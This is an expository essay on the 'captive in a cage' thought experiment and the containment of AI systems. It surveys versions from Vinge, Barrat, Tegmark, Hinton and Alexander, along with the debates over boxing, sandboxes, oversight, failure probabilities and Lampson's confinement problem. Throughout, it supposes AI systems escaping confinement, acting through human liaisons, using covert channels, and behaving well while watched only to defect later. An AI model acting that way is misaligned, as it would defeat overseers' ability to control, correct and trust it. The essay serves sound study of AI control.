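# The captive-in-a-cage thought experiment and the containment of AI systems that are given tools, internet access and regular work

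## The thought experiment and its main versions

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the captive-in-a-cage thought experiment to argue about whether people could confine an AI system more capable than themselves and still get work out of it. The reader takes the place of the AI, locked in a cage by less intelligent jailers. The jailers want work done, and a prisoner without tools can do little, so they pass in tools, set up a network connection and come by to discuss the job. The reader then judges how long the cage would hold, and writers who tell the story generally expect the answer to be "not long".

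The argument is that useful work requires contact with the world, with information coming in and results going out, and that a captive can turn any such contact to another purpose. A captive cleverer than its jailers can think of misuses they did not foresee and so did not guard against. The more useful the jailers make their captive, then, the less secure the cage becomes. If the *capability gap* (the difference in speed, skill or number between captive and jailers) is wide enough, no arrangement is both useful and secure. The argument also assumes that the captive wants to leave. Human readers assume this without noticing, but critics of the comparison dispute whether an AI would want to.

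### Five versions, 1993 to 2026

The oldest of the five comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought that people could use their results safely by surrounding the machines with rules or physical barriers. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". To argue against physical confinement, he asked readers to imagine being shut in their own houses, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had "little doubt" that over some years of the captive's time, the captive could come up with advice to the masters that would incidentally set the captive free.

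If the masters think a million times slower than the captive, five years for the captive last a little over two and a half minutes for them. While a master spends ten seconds reading one sentence, the captive has almost four months to compose the next. But the ratio also restricts the captive, because the masters could read only about sixteen such sentences in those five years. Vinge's confidence therefore depends on how much a mind could achieve with a few well-prepared sentences, addressed to people who take them as help.

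Vinge considered speed the lesser kind of superiority, and called a fast mind of human quality "weakly superhuman". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, and the house story does not try to describe one. Drexler had also proposed building rules into the machine. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, which competition would favour. Later writers apply the same objection to the cage itself.

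James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), widens the gap between captive and guards to one between species. His captive is an AI called the Busy Child, which improves its own program until it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. Its makers anticipated this and have already disconnected its supercomputer from every network. Barrat asks readers to imagine waking in a prison guarded by mice they can talk to. The mice set no particular task. The captive offers them food, money, longer lives, and protection from whatever the rival nation of cats is building. Fear of the cats may be why the mice began the project.

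Barrat concluded that the guards would lose even if they held to a single rule, never to connect the machine to anything, and that one failure would be enough. He argued that no small group of people should be in a position where their actions decide whether a great many others die, and that developers should settle how an AI is disposed towards humans before they build it. In the same chapter he warned that people who bargain with a superintelligence as they would with a person are at a huge disadvantage. This warning is in tension with his story, which works by putting a person in the machine's place. An instructor at Roanoke College nevertheless used the mice as a discussion question, asking students how they would feel about their captors and how they would try to escape.

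Vinge gave his captive no particular motive for escaping. Barrat gave a general one, that a machine with any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) based the motive on the captive's assigned work. A disease has killed everyone over the age of five except the reader, and a group of kindergartners has locked the reader in a cell and assigned them to help humanity flourish. The children fear a breakout and veto anything that looks like one. They will not let the captive out to show them how to plant food, so the captive has to give them written instructions, but must first teach them to read. They also refuse to bring power tools into the cell, because they do not understand the tools well enough to be sure that the captive could not use them to escape.

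Tegmark bet that the reader would try to break out even while completely sharing the children's goal, because the work would go better from outside. Resentment plays no part in the decision. The captive pursues the keepers' intended goal by means they did not intend. An AI that did the same would be *misaligned*, a term that covers pursuing ends, or using means, that the developers and users did not intend.

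Tegmark applied the lesson to Prometheus, a fictional AI whose owners, a team called the Omegas, make money by having it do piecework on an online marketplace. He thought it highly likely that Prometheus would get out in a way its keepers had not anticipated. But he based this on flaws in the Omegas' particular arrangements, and he told readers to take the chapter's plots "with a grain of salt". His claim is narrower than Vinge's. He was also more explicit that anything the kindergartners keep out of the cell as a precaution slows the work they locked the captive up to do.

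Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, offered a version without a cage. Speaking at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he asked his audience to imagine that they were in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and also worked for them. MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025) reproduced wording in which the listener starts as the adult but, in the next sentence, becomes the one whom smarter beings get around. Matt Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) reported a clearer form of the comparison, in which AI systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

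In Hinton's version, the captive works for very young employers. He concluded that trying to keep AI systems submissive is "not going to work", and he proposed changing what they care about. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby controlling its mother. He therefore argued that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI, though he said he did not know how to do it technically. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told the same conference that this was the wrong framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

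The most recent version, Scott Alexander's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026), is the one that most closely resembles office work. Decker, an economics blogger, had compared the alignment of AI (getting its aims to match what people intend) to aviation safety, where engineers find and fix faults one at a time. In Alexander's story, Decker falls into Hell and demons enslave him. Most of them are less intelligent than he is, and all are far slower, taking hours to do what he does in a minute and weeks to do what he does in an hour. They make him write their books of magic, research their spells and summarise their emails. They beat him for mistakes, and harder for escape attempts, and after a while he avoids both.

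Then he learns that the demons plan to copy him and a dozen or so friends a million times each, and to give the copies great strength and full access to the realm from which the demons draw most of their power. There would then be about ten thousand demons and ten million humans. He asks three of the demons how they intend to keep control. The first says that the beatings have worked so far. The second expects to find the right methods by experiment, once the stronger slaves exist. The third relies on insurance premiums, which will rise for any slave trader who trains slaves badly.

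The speed gap is small compared with Vinge's, and the cleverest demons are only slightly smarter than Decker, so numbers and new powers would decide the outcome. Alexander therefore concluded that good behaviour from a captive the jailers can still punish is poor evidence of how that captive will behave once they can't. He placed AI systems somewhere between airplanes and humans, at a point nobody knows, and recommended that anyone with a reason to expect easy alignment first ask, "would this work on me?"

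### From a prisoner who talks to one who works

The basic story has no canonical author, and none of the five versions contains all its parts. Vinge's captive has limited access to data and gives advice. Tegmark's has a job but no tools. Alexander's has a job and the office email, but the Hell in his story seems to have no internet.

*That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the nearest early match for the network connection. In it, all of humanity is the captive, living in a simulation on a computer that belongs to slower, less intelligent aliens. The humans study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and gain power over the aliens' world within three alien days, which last half a billion years for the humans. But the aliens assign no work, and are still trying to teach the humans to say "rock". Yudkowsky's moral was mainly about how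 much a fast and able mind could infer from very little data.

By 2023 his version left out the persuasion. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast *Bankless*, he compared an AI to a civilisation of a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who think ten thousand times faster than humans and "start out connected to the internet". He said such a civilisation would find people extremely slow and would want its own physical infrastructure, even with plenty of humans willing to help.

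In the older version of the problem, the captive only talks. Yudkowsky's AI-box thought experiment, as described in Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation*, gives the AI a text interface and five hours with a person who knows that their one decision is whether to let it out. Alexander's demons never face such a decision. They hand over the emails, forget to keep their clerk out of earshot of a council meeting, and order more copies of a worker who has done well, and each step looks to them like ordinary management. Tegmark's Omegas fall in between, since they put Prometheus to paid work but try to pass that work through channels narrow enough to monitor.

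If a working captive gains a little more access with every job, the jailers' control depends less on a locked door. *The Zookeeper* (2026), an essay that reverses the roles and makes a gorilla the keeper, goes further. It builds on what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, in which gorillas have no control over their own future because a more intelligent species does. The essay argues that a zookeeper's control comes from understanding the gorilla better than the gorilla understands the zookeeper, not from the cage. Zoos still use cages, though, and the practical difficulty with a working AI is to say what containment can do when the job requires gaps in it.

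### Terms for the parts of the cage

"Cage" covers several arrangements that computer security specialists distinguish. The broadest is *containment*, which means limiting what an AI system can affect, whatever it may want. A firm that lets an AI draft payments but gives it no means of sending them is containing it. *Boxing* is containment by isolation, with only a few controlled ways in and out, and Vinge's house with its limited data access is a box. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe the usual proposal as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. A liaison who alone can decide to release the AI is a *gatekeeper*. Boxing limits a system's usefulness least if the system only answers questions, since it may need no other contact with the world, and most if its job is to act in the world.

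An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Barrat's scientists create one when they unplug the Busy Child. A *sandbox* is a restricted computing environment in which a program can run without reaching other systems. The Omegas use one for a program that transcribes audio. After each recording, the system wipes the program's memory and reinstalls it from scratch, so that it carries nothing over to the next. Unlike an air gap, a sandbox is usually software, so its protection depends on that software having no exploitable faults.

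A *channel* is any route by which information or effects pass between an AI and the world, including the people who read its output. The Busy Child's computer is air-gapped but still has a channel, because the scientists look at its terminal. Vinge's captive needs only this kind of channel, because only advice leaves the house.

An *agent* is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. A model that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues the refund is working as an agent. Each of its tools is a channel, so nobody can strictly box an agent and still have it do this work. Its keepers have to narrow the channels and watch what goes through them. An *overseer* is a person or system that watches an AI's work and can correct or stop it, such as a second program that reads an agent's commands and blocks any that fall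 outside the assignment. Alexander's demons are also overseers, but they do the job poorly. They leave Decker alone as long as he flatters them a little and the finished work is halfway acceptable.

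## What the comparison with a captive can and cannot show

Readers who picture themselves in the cage mostly conclude that it would fail, but a hunch about one's own cunning is hard to test. The reasoning behind the hunch is easier to test as a list of premises and a conclusion:

1. The captive is more capable than its jailers.
2. The captive has some reason to cross the limits they set.
3. Useful work requires channels between the captive and the world.
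4. The jailers cannot check everything that passes through those channels.
5. Therefore, a cage that permits useful work will not hold for long.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. A captive could outclass its jailers, want to leave and send out work that nobody inspects, and still have no way to escape. The argument also needs an escape route that the captive can use and the jailers miss. "For long" depends on how many chances the captive gets and whether the jailers can repair the cage after a failure. Storytellers usually fill these gaps by exaggerating. Vinge made the captive a million times faster than its masters, and Barrat stipulated that a single failure would be enough. A working AI may fit neither description, so the premises also need testing under less extreme assumptions.

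### How much more capable the captive is

Speed is the easiest kind of superiority to quantify. For example, at Vinge's ratio of a million to one, a jailer's ten-minute coffee break gives the captive ten million minutes, or about 19 years. At the ratio of ten thousand to one that Yudkowsky used in 2023, the same break lasts the captive 69 days, and at a hundred to one it lasts less than 17 hours. Vinge guessed that a mind that was merely fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at his ratio would be tens of thousands of years for the captive.

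The calculation covers only time to think. If the captive needs to run an experiment in the outside world, or needs a jailer to do something, it has to wait at the outside world's pace. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, granted that simulation and careful use of existing data could greatly speed up an AI's research, but thought that radical inventions might still be hard for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. The ratio also compares the captive with human jailers, but a program that checks outgoing messages runs at machine speed and without breaks.

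In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the picture of a captive more intelligent than its jailers. They argued that the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have gained power through knowledge and tools while their brains have stayed much the same. The jailers can use AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

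That helps the jailers only if they can trust their own AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, expect that people will not know how to steer any of these systems well enough, and that the systems could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus replied that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion, but neither side has much evidence.

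In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considered whether AI might end up only slightly beyond the most capable people, so that people could still follow its reasoning with effort and help. He doubted it, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of what a mind can do. He thought it more realistic that an AI would be vastly superior in some respects and still inferior in others. In that case "more capable" is too coarse a description, and the jailers need to know whether the captive is strong in the skills needed to escape.

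Real prisons are a counterexample to the idea that the cleverer party wins. They hold many people who are cleverer than the guards on duty, and a wall can hold a prisoner whom the guards could not outwit. HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026, and only four of the escapees were still at large 30 days later. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) put the prison population at 87,342 at the end of that year, or about one escape for every 6,200 prisoners.

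HMPPS's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026* reports that 179 prisoners were released by mistake in the same year, nearly thirteen times the number who escaped. A further 78 absconded, which generally means walking away from an open prison. Temporary release, which lets prisoners out for purposes such as work, training and family contact, failed 925 times, and in 51 of those cases the prisoner did not come back. These are counts, not rates, so they cannot show that a day on temporary release is riskier than a day in a cell. But they do show that few prisoners escaped, and that many more got out through an administrative error or stayed out after the prison had approved their temporary release.

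Prisons are also a poor guide to cases where the captive is far more intelligent than its guards. Even the cleverest prisoner and the dullest guard are close in mental ability compared with Vinge's captive and its masters. Prison builders have had centuries of escapes to learn from, but the first people to confine a new kind of mind would have none. An escaped program may also be able to copy itself, whereas police looking for an escaped prisoner have only one person to find.

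Still, software controls, like a wall, can work without outthinking the captive. Narayanan and Kapoor listed several. *Least privilege* gives a system access only to the resources its task requires. A *circuit breaker* stops operations automatically when they pass a preset safety threshold, and a *fail-safe* puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such controls would be enough without alignment. Either way, somebody has to build them correctly and decide in advance what access each task requires. That decision gets harder as the work becomes more varied and open-ended, so these controls best suit a system with a narrow job.

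### Whether the captive wants to leave

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker compared AI development to aviation rather than to guarding a prisoner. Engineers mandate inspections after a crash, he wrote, but they also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for deviations, and he expected AI developers to do the same. Developers train AI to accomplish the goals they want, and he saw no categorical difference between training it to write code and training it not to kill people. If he is right, a misbehaving AI has a fault, and developers can look for it without anyone trying to hide it from them.

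Alexander replied by asking whether such training would work on oneself. Punishment may remove the captive's wish to leave or may only teach the captive to wait, and the jailers see the same good behaviour either way. A commenter on Decker's post applied the same point to AI, writing that developers who train a highly capable system to behave cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see.

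Alexander's question is a good check on complacency, but it assumes part of what is in dispute. A human captive already wants freedom, because of evolution and a lifetime outside the cell, and the jailers' training has to work against that wish. An AI has had no life outside the cell, and its training produced whatever goals it has. "It wouldn't work on me" is therefore weak evidence about the AI. It is still some evidence, because developers train a language model to continue text that humans wrote before they train it to be a helpful assistant, and the first stage can leave habits that later training has to remove.

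The differences between humans and AI can also make an AI more dangerous than a prisoner, because an AI that lacks a prisoner's longing for freedom may also lack a prisoner's conscience. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well, although parents can only influence a child's brain from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that children turn out kind mainly because evolution gave them drives towards compassion and fitting in, and that nobody understands those drives well enough to write them down.

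The premise does not require an AI to long for freedom. Tegmark's captive breaks out because the assigned work would go better from outside, so an AI that wants only to finish its task could still have a reason to cross a limit. In Byrnes's more exact version, an AI would tend to escape human control if it were capable enough and wanted some result in the world more than it wanted to obey and follow norms.

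He also gave reasons to expect that someone will build such an AI even if a safe design exists. Some people who badly want better solar cells, victory in a war or a lot of money will conclude that the best tool is an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. The premise is therefore doubtful for a given AI but much more plausible for at least one among many. But when a single firm is deciding how to contain a single system, all that matters is whether the premise is true of that system.

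Another reader of Decker's post attributed the dispute to a disagreement about whether current AI is aligned. Decker thinks it is, and that future AI will resemble it and so be aligned too. His opponents also expect future AI to resemble current AI, but they think current AI is not aligned, because it does not reliably do what it knows its users would want. Unlike a story about a prisoner, tests of what models pursue can provide evidence about whether current AI is aligned.

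### Useful work and the hands called Alice

It is easy to build a cage that an AI cannot escape. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI is "safe, but useless", because a machine that cannot affect the world cannot cure cancer or invent new technology, as its makers wanted it to.

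Suppose the jailers let the AI talk to only one person, Alice, hoping that it will produce extraordinary new technology through her. If the technology is beyond what people could have devised, Alice will have to do many things that she does not fully understand. She orders the parts, follows the instructions and switches the result on. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI already has arms and legs in this case, because Alice acts for it.

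The argument works even if Alice is immune to persuasion. She never decides to release anything. Her job is to carry out the AI's instructions, and her jailer colleagues want her to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe that a sufficiently clever AI could probably talk its gatekeeper into releasing it, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

How much power Alice hands over depends on how much of the AI's work she can check. If the AI sends her a proof and a simple program verifies every step, she doesn't have to trust the AI about that proof. If it sends her a translation, a bilingual colleague can read both versions. If it sends her plans for a machine that works on principles nobody has met before, she faces a task that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to checking a device built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick the inspector. The conflict between usefulness and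 isolation is therefore sharpest for inventions that no human could produce or verify, and much milder for jobs whose results are easier to check than to produce.

Much valuable work may be checkable. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that people can get almost everything they want from "tool" AI without building the more general and autonomous systems that might escape control, and that tool AI is probably manageable in principle. If that is right, AI systems would still need channels to the outside world to do useful work, but narrow ones might be enough. Narrow channels have drawbacks, though, and someone has to be willing to accept them.

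Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to keep an AI tightly constrained for long. They argue that a company that did so would lose out to a more reckless one. They find the old debate about keeping AI in a box rather quaint, because AI firms now work hard to connect their systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email, photos and calendars.

Competition gives jailers a reason not to build a good cage, but it doesn't show that they couldn't build one. The five-step argument is about what a cage can do. Predicting what firms will pay for requires evidence about firms, and regulators can change those spending decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to the meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries, where companies once competed by cutting corners on safety. In their account, such races end when regulation makes firms bear the costs of their own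 poor safety. They excluded military AI from that analysis.

### What the jailers can check

The two camps nearly agree that the jailers of a busy captive will not check everything it does, but they disagree about whether the jailers can check enough. Yudkowsky and Soares write that widely used AI will produce far too many interactions for people to monitor effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far more optimistic, think that requiring a human to approve every action would usually destroy most of the benefit of automation. The human would either approve actions without really reviewing them or lose out to a less safe competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a human when behaviour departs from what is expected, designs that make actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

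All of these depend on somebody having an idea of what to look for. Conitzer considered the case where nobody does. He noted that nobody can give an example of an option humans could not conceive of, since giving one would mean having conceived of it. He therefore put humans in the AI's position, imagining that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, and told the results as a series of memoirs by the humans.

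In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they spear an anteater that threatens a colony. They eventually farm anteaters across a large part of the land and release them beside the colonies so they can kill the animals there, and some of the anteaters eat many ants before they die. The ants would never have agreed to this, but they could not have forbidden it because they cannot form the concept of a farm. Jailers in the ants' position could not write a complete list of forbidden acts, however careful they were.

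The ants could instead list the acts they permit and forbid everything else. This is sounder because they don't have to foresee every misuse, but Conitzer's later memoirs show its drawbacks. In one, the humans may only pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal treatment because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse. Even permitted acts may be unsafe, since humans who are allowed to redirect ants could send them towards an anteater and then have the satisfaction of killing the anteater.

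Conitzer's ant analogy supports only the premise about checking, because he was not writing about escape, set aside whether the AI would want to follow instructions, and assumed that each kind of alignment was technically possible. He also conceded that the analogy fails badly in places, since ants did not create humans and could never have made them serve ants' purposes. It applies only to an AI whose advantage over people is roughly as large as people's advantage over ants. If the AI's advantage is smaller, a person could more often have thought of the forbidden act, and it is worthwhile to pay people to think of such acts in advance.

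Neither ants nor a prison governor can look inside a human captive's head, but developers can inspect and change every one of a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Belrose and Pope, as quoted by Byrnes, rely heavily on this difference. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, *gradient descent* (the training procedure that adjusts the weights to improve performance) would tend to dismantle the plan, because the same circuitry could be doing something useful for the task instead. Developers also control everything the AI sees. They can test it in many simulated settings and reset its memory each time, so that it cannot adapt to the tests.

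This is a serious objection to the captive story. Vinge's prisoner has years to plan and remembers all of them, while its masters know only what it chooses to send. A captive is in a far weaker position if its jailers can copy it, rehearse a situation with the copy a thousand times and then wipe its memory. But although developers can copy and reset today's models whenever they like, interpreting the models' internal workings is much harder.

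Byrnes wrote that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, explaining satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work, while an aircraft designer could usually explain a plane's odd behaviour quickly. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, was more hopeful and expected fairly rigorous methods within a decade. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares saw a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them, and thought that slow progress in closing it undermined the hope that access to the weights had offered. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the problem. Researchers at the leading AI companies who work on the problem flatly denied this, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's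 book.

Resets also have a limit. Byrnes expects future AI to keep learning while it works, as people do, so a system that passed a test on Monday would be a different system by Friday. Belrose answered that developers can include such learning in their experiments, and that they can cut an AI's reasoning short, force it to explain itself in ordinary language or roll it back to an earlier state. These measures remain possible, but they get in the way of the work, as isolation does. An assistant that forgets every project overnight is less useful than one that remembers, so users will want memory, and each month of memory takes the system further from the version that the developers tested.

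Editing can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Sam Marks, another participant in the discussion, worried that rewarding an AI for answers that look good to human raters may train it to make answers look good. He also suspected that Belrose and Pope had in mind systems not much smarter than the smartest humans, and he was very optimistic about systems in that range himself. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that their essay went further, claiming that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, even up to very high levels of capability.

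Greenblatt thought this reasoning would work if each generation were aligned in a fairly strong sense. It does not clearly work if only the safeguards around each generation prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Those safeguards have to be rebuilt for each generation, whereas alignment might carry over, and an AI that is merely contained may defect once its tasks become too hard for people to oversee.

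### How long "for long" is

Even a very good cage meets a problem of numbers. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of a containment failure is 1 in 100,000 on any one task, and that the captive does 100,000 tasks. Suppose also that the tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on any other. The chance that every task passes safely is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, which is about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%. For *n* tasks with a failure chance of *p* each, the formula is:

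P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a million tasks, the chance rises above 99.99%. To keep the chance to 1% over the original 100,000 tasks, the jailers would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million. These rates are invented for the example and are not estimates for a real system.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that tasks fail independently. If the same hidden flaw determines whether every task fails, the chance of any failure is only 1 in 100,000, but if the flaw exists, all 100,000 tasks fail. If exactly one task in the batch is bound to fail and nobody knows which, each task still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, but a failure somewhere in the batch is certain. The single-task figure is therefore compatible with an overall chance of failure anywhere between 0.001% and 100%. The average number of failures is one in every case, but they may come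 singly or all together.

A less extreme case may be more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cage has a weak spot, which the captive finds on 1 task in 10,000, and a 90% chance that it has none. The average risk per task is still 1 in 100,000. But the chance of any failure over 100,000 tasks is about 10%, compared with 63% if the risk were independent on each task. If the weak spot exists, the jailers should expect about ten failures over that many tasks, so a long record without failures would be good evidence that it doesn't.

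Copies of an AI model share its weights, which makes their failures dependent, since a fault in one copy is likely to be a fault in all. Resetting a copy's memory reduces dependence between tasks, because the copy can't use what it learned on one task to do better on the next. The formula doesn't work at all if the captive chooses when to misbehave. A prisoner who behaves on 99,999 occasions because the guard is watching has not shown a failure rate of less than 1 in 99,999. The clean record is evidence only about occasions that look the same to the captive as the ones in the record.

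Whether one failure matters also depends on what the jailers can do afterwards. Most of the escaped prisoners in England and Wales were back within a month, and the prisons stayed open. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expected that people could recover from AI failures in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must align an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work on the first try once it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, replied that a long continuum separates the two conditions. They gave the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They argued that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, in which developers can observe problems and correct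 them, as OpenAI did by releasing successive models and patching the faults that appeared.

Kraus also found the sharp divide between safe and fatal systems unproven, though he did not rule it out. The meaning of the 63% would depend on this disagreement. If failures are recoverable, the first one does harm, but the jailers can learn from it and their failure rate should fall afterwards. If the first serious failure is final, there is no later chance to apply what it taught them.

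### Possibility, burden of proof and probability

Barnett and colleagues complained more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables where they should offer evidence. They criticized, for example, a comparison with dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that if people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew, because the adults would act together and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues replied that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, since there are no dragons.

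The same goes for captives who think a million times faster than their guards. But Barnett and colleagues also argued from comparisons, with cars, planes, Microsoft and genetically enhanced humans, just as Decker argued from aviation. Someone who has already decided how dangerous AI is can usually find a comparison to match. Kraus noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares also argue by comparison in their supplement. They concede that some historical comparisons make alignment look easier, then list ways superintelligent AI could be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Kraus called this "simply another analogy" and offered one in return, that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives while AI so far descends mostly from comparatively harmless chat assistants.

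A comparison can still establish that something is possible. One coherent case is enough to refute the claim that confinement makes any captive safe. In the story, a locked door separates the captive from the jailers, but Alice carries the captive's work out through it every day. A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay defended artificial demonstrations of AI misbehaviour on similar grounds, as a way to show plausibility rather than to prove anything.

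The comparison can also shift the burden of proof. A developer who gives a highly capable AI tools, a network connection and regular work is relying on at least one of the premises being false in its case, or on the captive having no move that would free it. The story gives others a reason to ask which. "We can reset it after every task" and "it can only send output that a simple program can verify" are partial answers. "It has behaved well so far" is a much weaker one, because Alexander's Decker also behaved well. Pessimists also have to show that the real system resembles the captive in the respects on which the story depends.

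The comparison with a captive cannot be used to estimate a probability, because imagined prisoners are not a sample. A reader's confidence that they could escape the cage mainly reflects how capable they think they are. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Both figures concern much more than whether an AI can be contained, and the captive story cannot show which is closer to the truth.

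## Theoretical results on confining a program

Computer scientists were writing about how to confine unintelligent programs twenty years before Vinge told his story. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program that belongs to somebody else, as when a firm enters its accounts into another company's tax software. The customer would have the wrong results as evidence if the program did the work badly, but would generally never find out if it passed the accounts to its owner. Lampson, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, asked how to run *any* such program so that it could not transmit information to anyone except its user.

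Lampson began with total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He found this "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry information. He then sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. *Storage channels* are files and other places where the program can leave data for someone to collect. *Legitimate channels* are outputs that belong to the job, such as the bill, which the program's owner has to see. *Covert channels* are side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load the program puts on the computer.

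Covert channels are hard to deal with because, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect can carry a message reliably, though it may take a very long time. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, but he argued that confinement was still possible. The program must keep no memory between uses, any untrusted program it calls must obey the same restrictions, and the user must be able to dictate what enters the legitimate and covert channels. Enforcing the last rule may mean deliberately slowing the program. A user who finds the slowdown unacceptable can allow some leakage and limit the amount.

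Lampson required only that a confined program not leak information, not that it keep working. He also placed no limits on what the program could output to its user. For a boxed AI, that output is the dangerous channel, because Vinge's captive escapes by advising its masters. A complete solution to Lampson's problem would stop an AI from signalling to a distant server, but would not restrict the advice it gives to the people in the room.

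### A leakproof world and an oracle

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating AI systems that exceed human ability inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, so that people could study them before giving them access to the real one. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". If nothing leaks out, the observers learn nothing, and as soon as they look, information has left the simulation and affected them.

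Chalmers also wanted to keep information from leaking in, since a system that understands its observers can plan what to show them. Here too he expected only partial success, because the design of a simulated world gives clues about its designers. He thought such a world would almost certainly fail to hold a system far beyond human ability, but could give people useful time to observe earlier, weaker ones. Today's language models do not meet his condition of keeping information out even at the start, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

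The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy connected Chalmers's idea with the older problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he proposed a protocol that he said "might delay" the harm from a superintelligent system. The protocol allows only questions that a person could have answered unaided, and it restricts the possible answers. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the scientist could have made the same choice without the AI. In the essay *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term, secure confinement unlikely.

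A single bad pick of this kind does no more harm than an unlucky guess. But over a hundred such questions, an AI that always picked the worse option would do much more harm than choosing by coin flip, so the scientist would need to record how its picks turn out. The protocol also rules out the inventions that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to want from a superintelligence, since nobody could have produced those unaided.

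An AI that only answers questions is called an *oracle*. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that oracles are not very safe, but are safer than AI systems that act. An oracle in a good physical box can get out only through people. People can also agree more easily on what a safe oracle is. Groups with opposed values would want an autonomous AI to pursue different ends, but they could all accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately.

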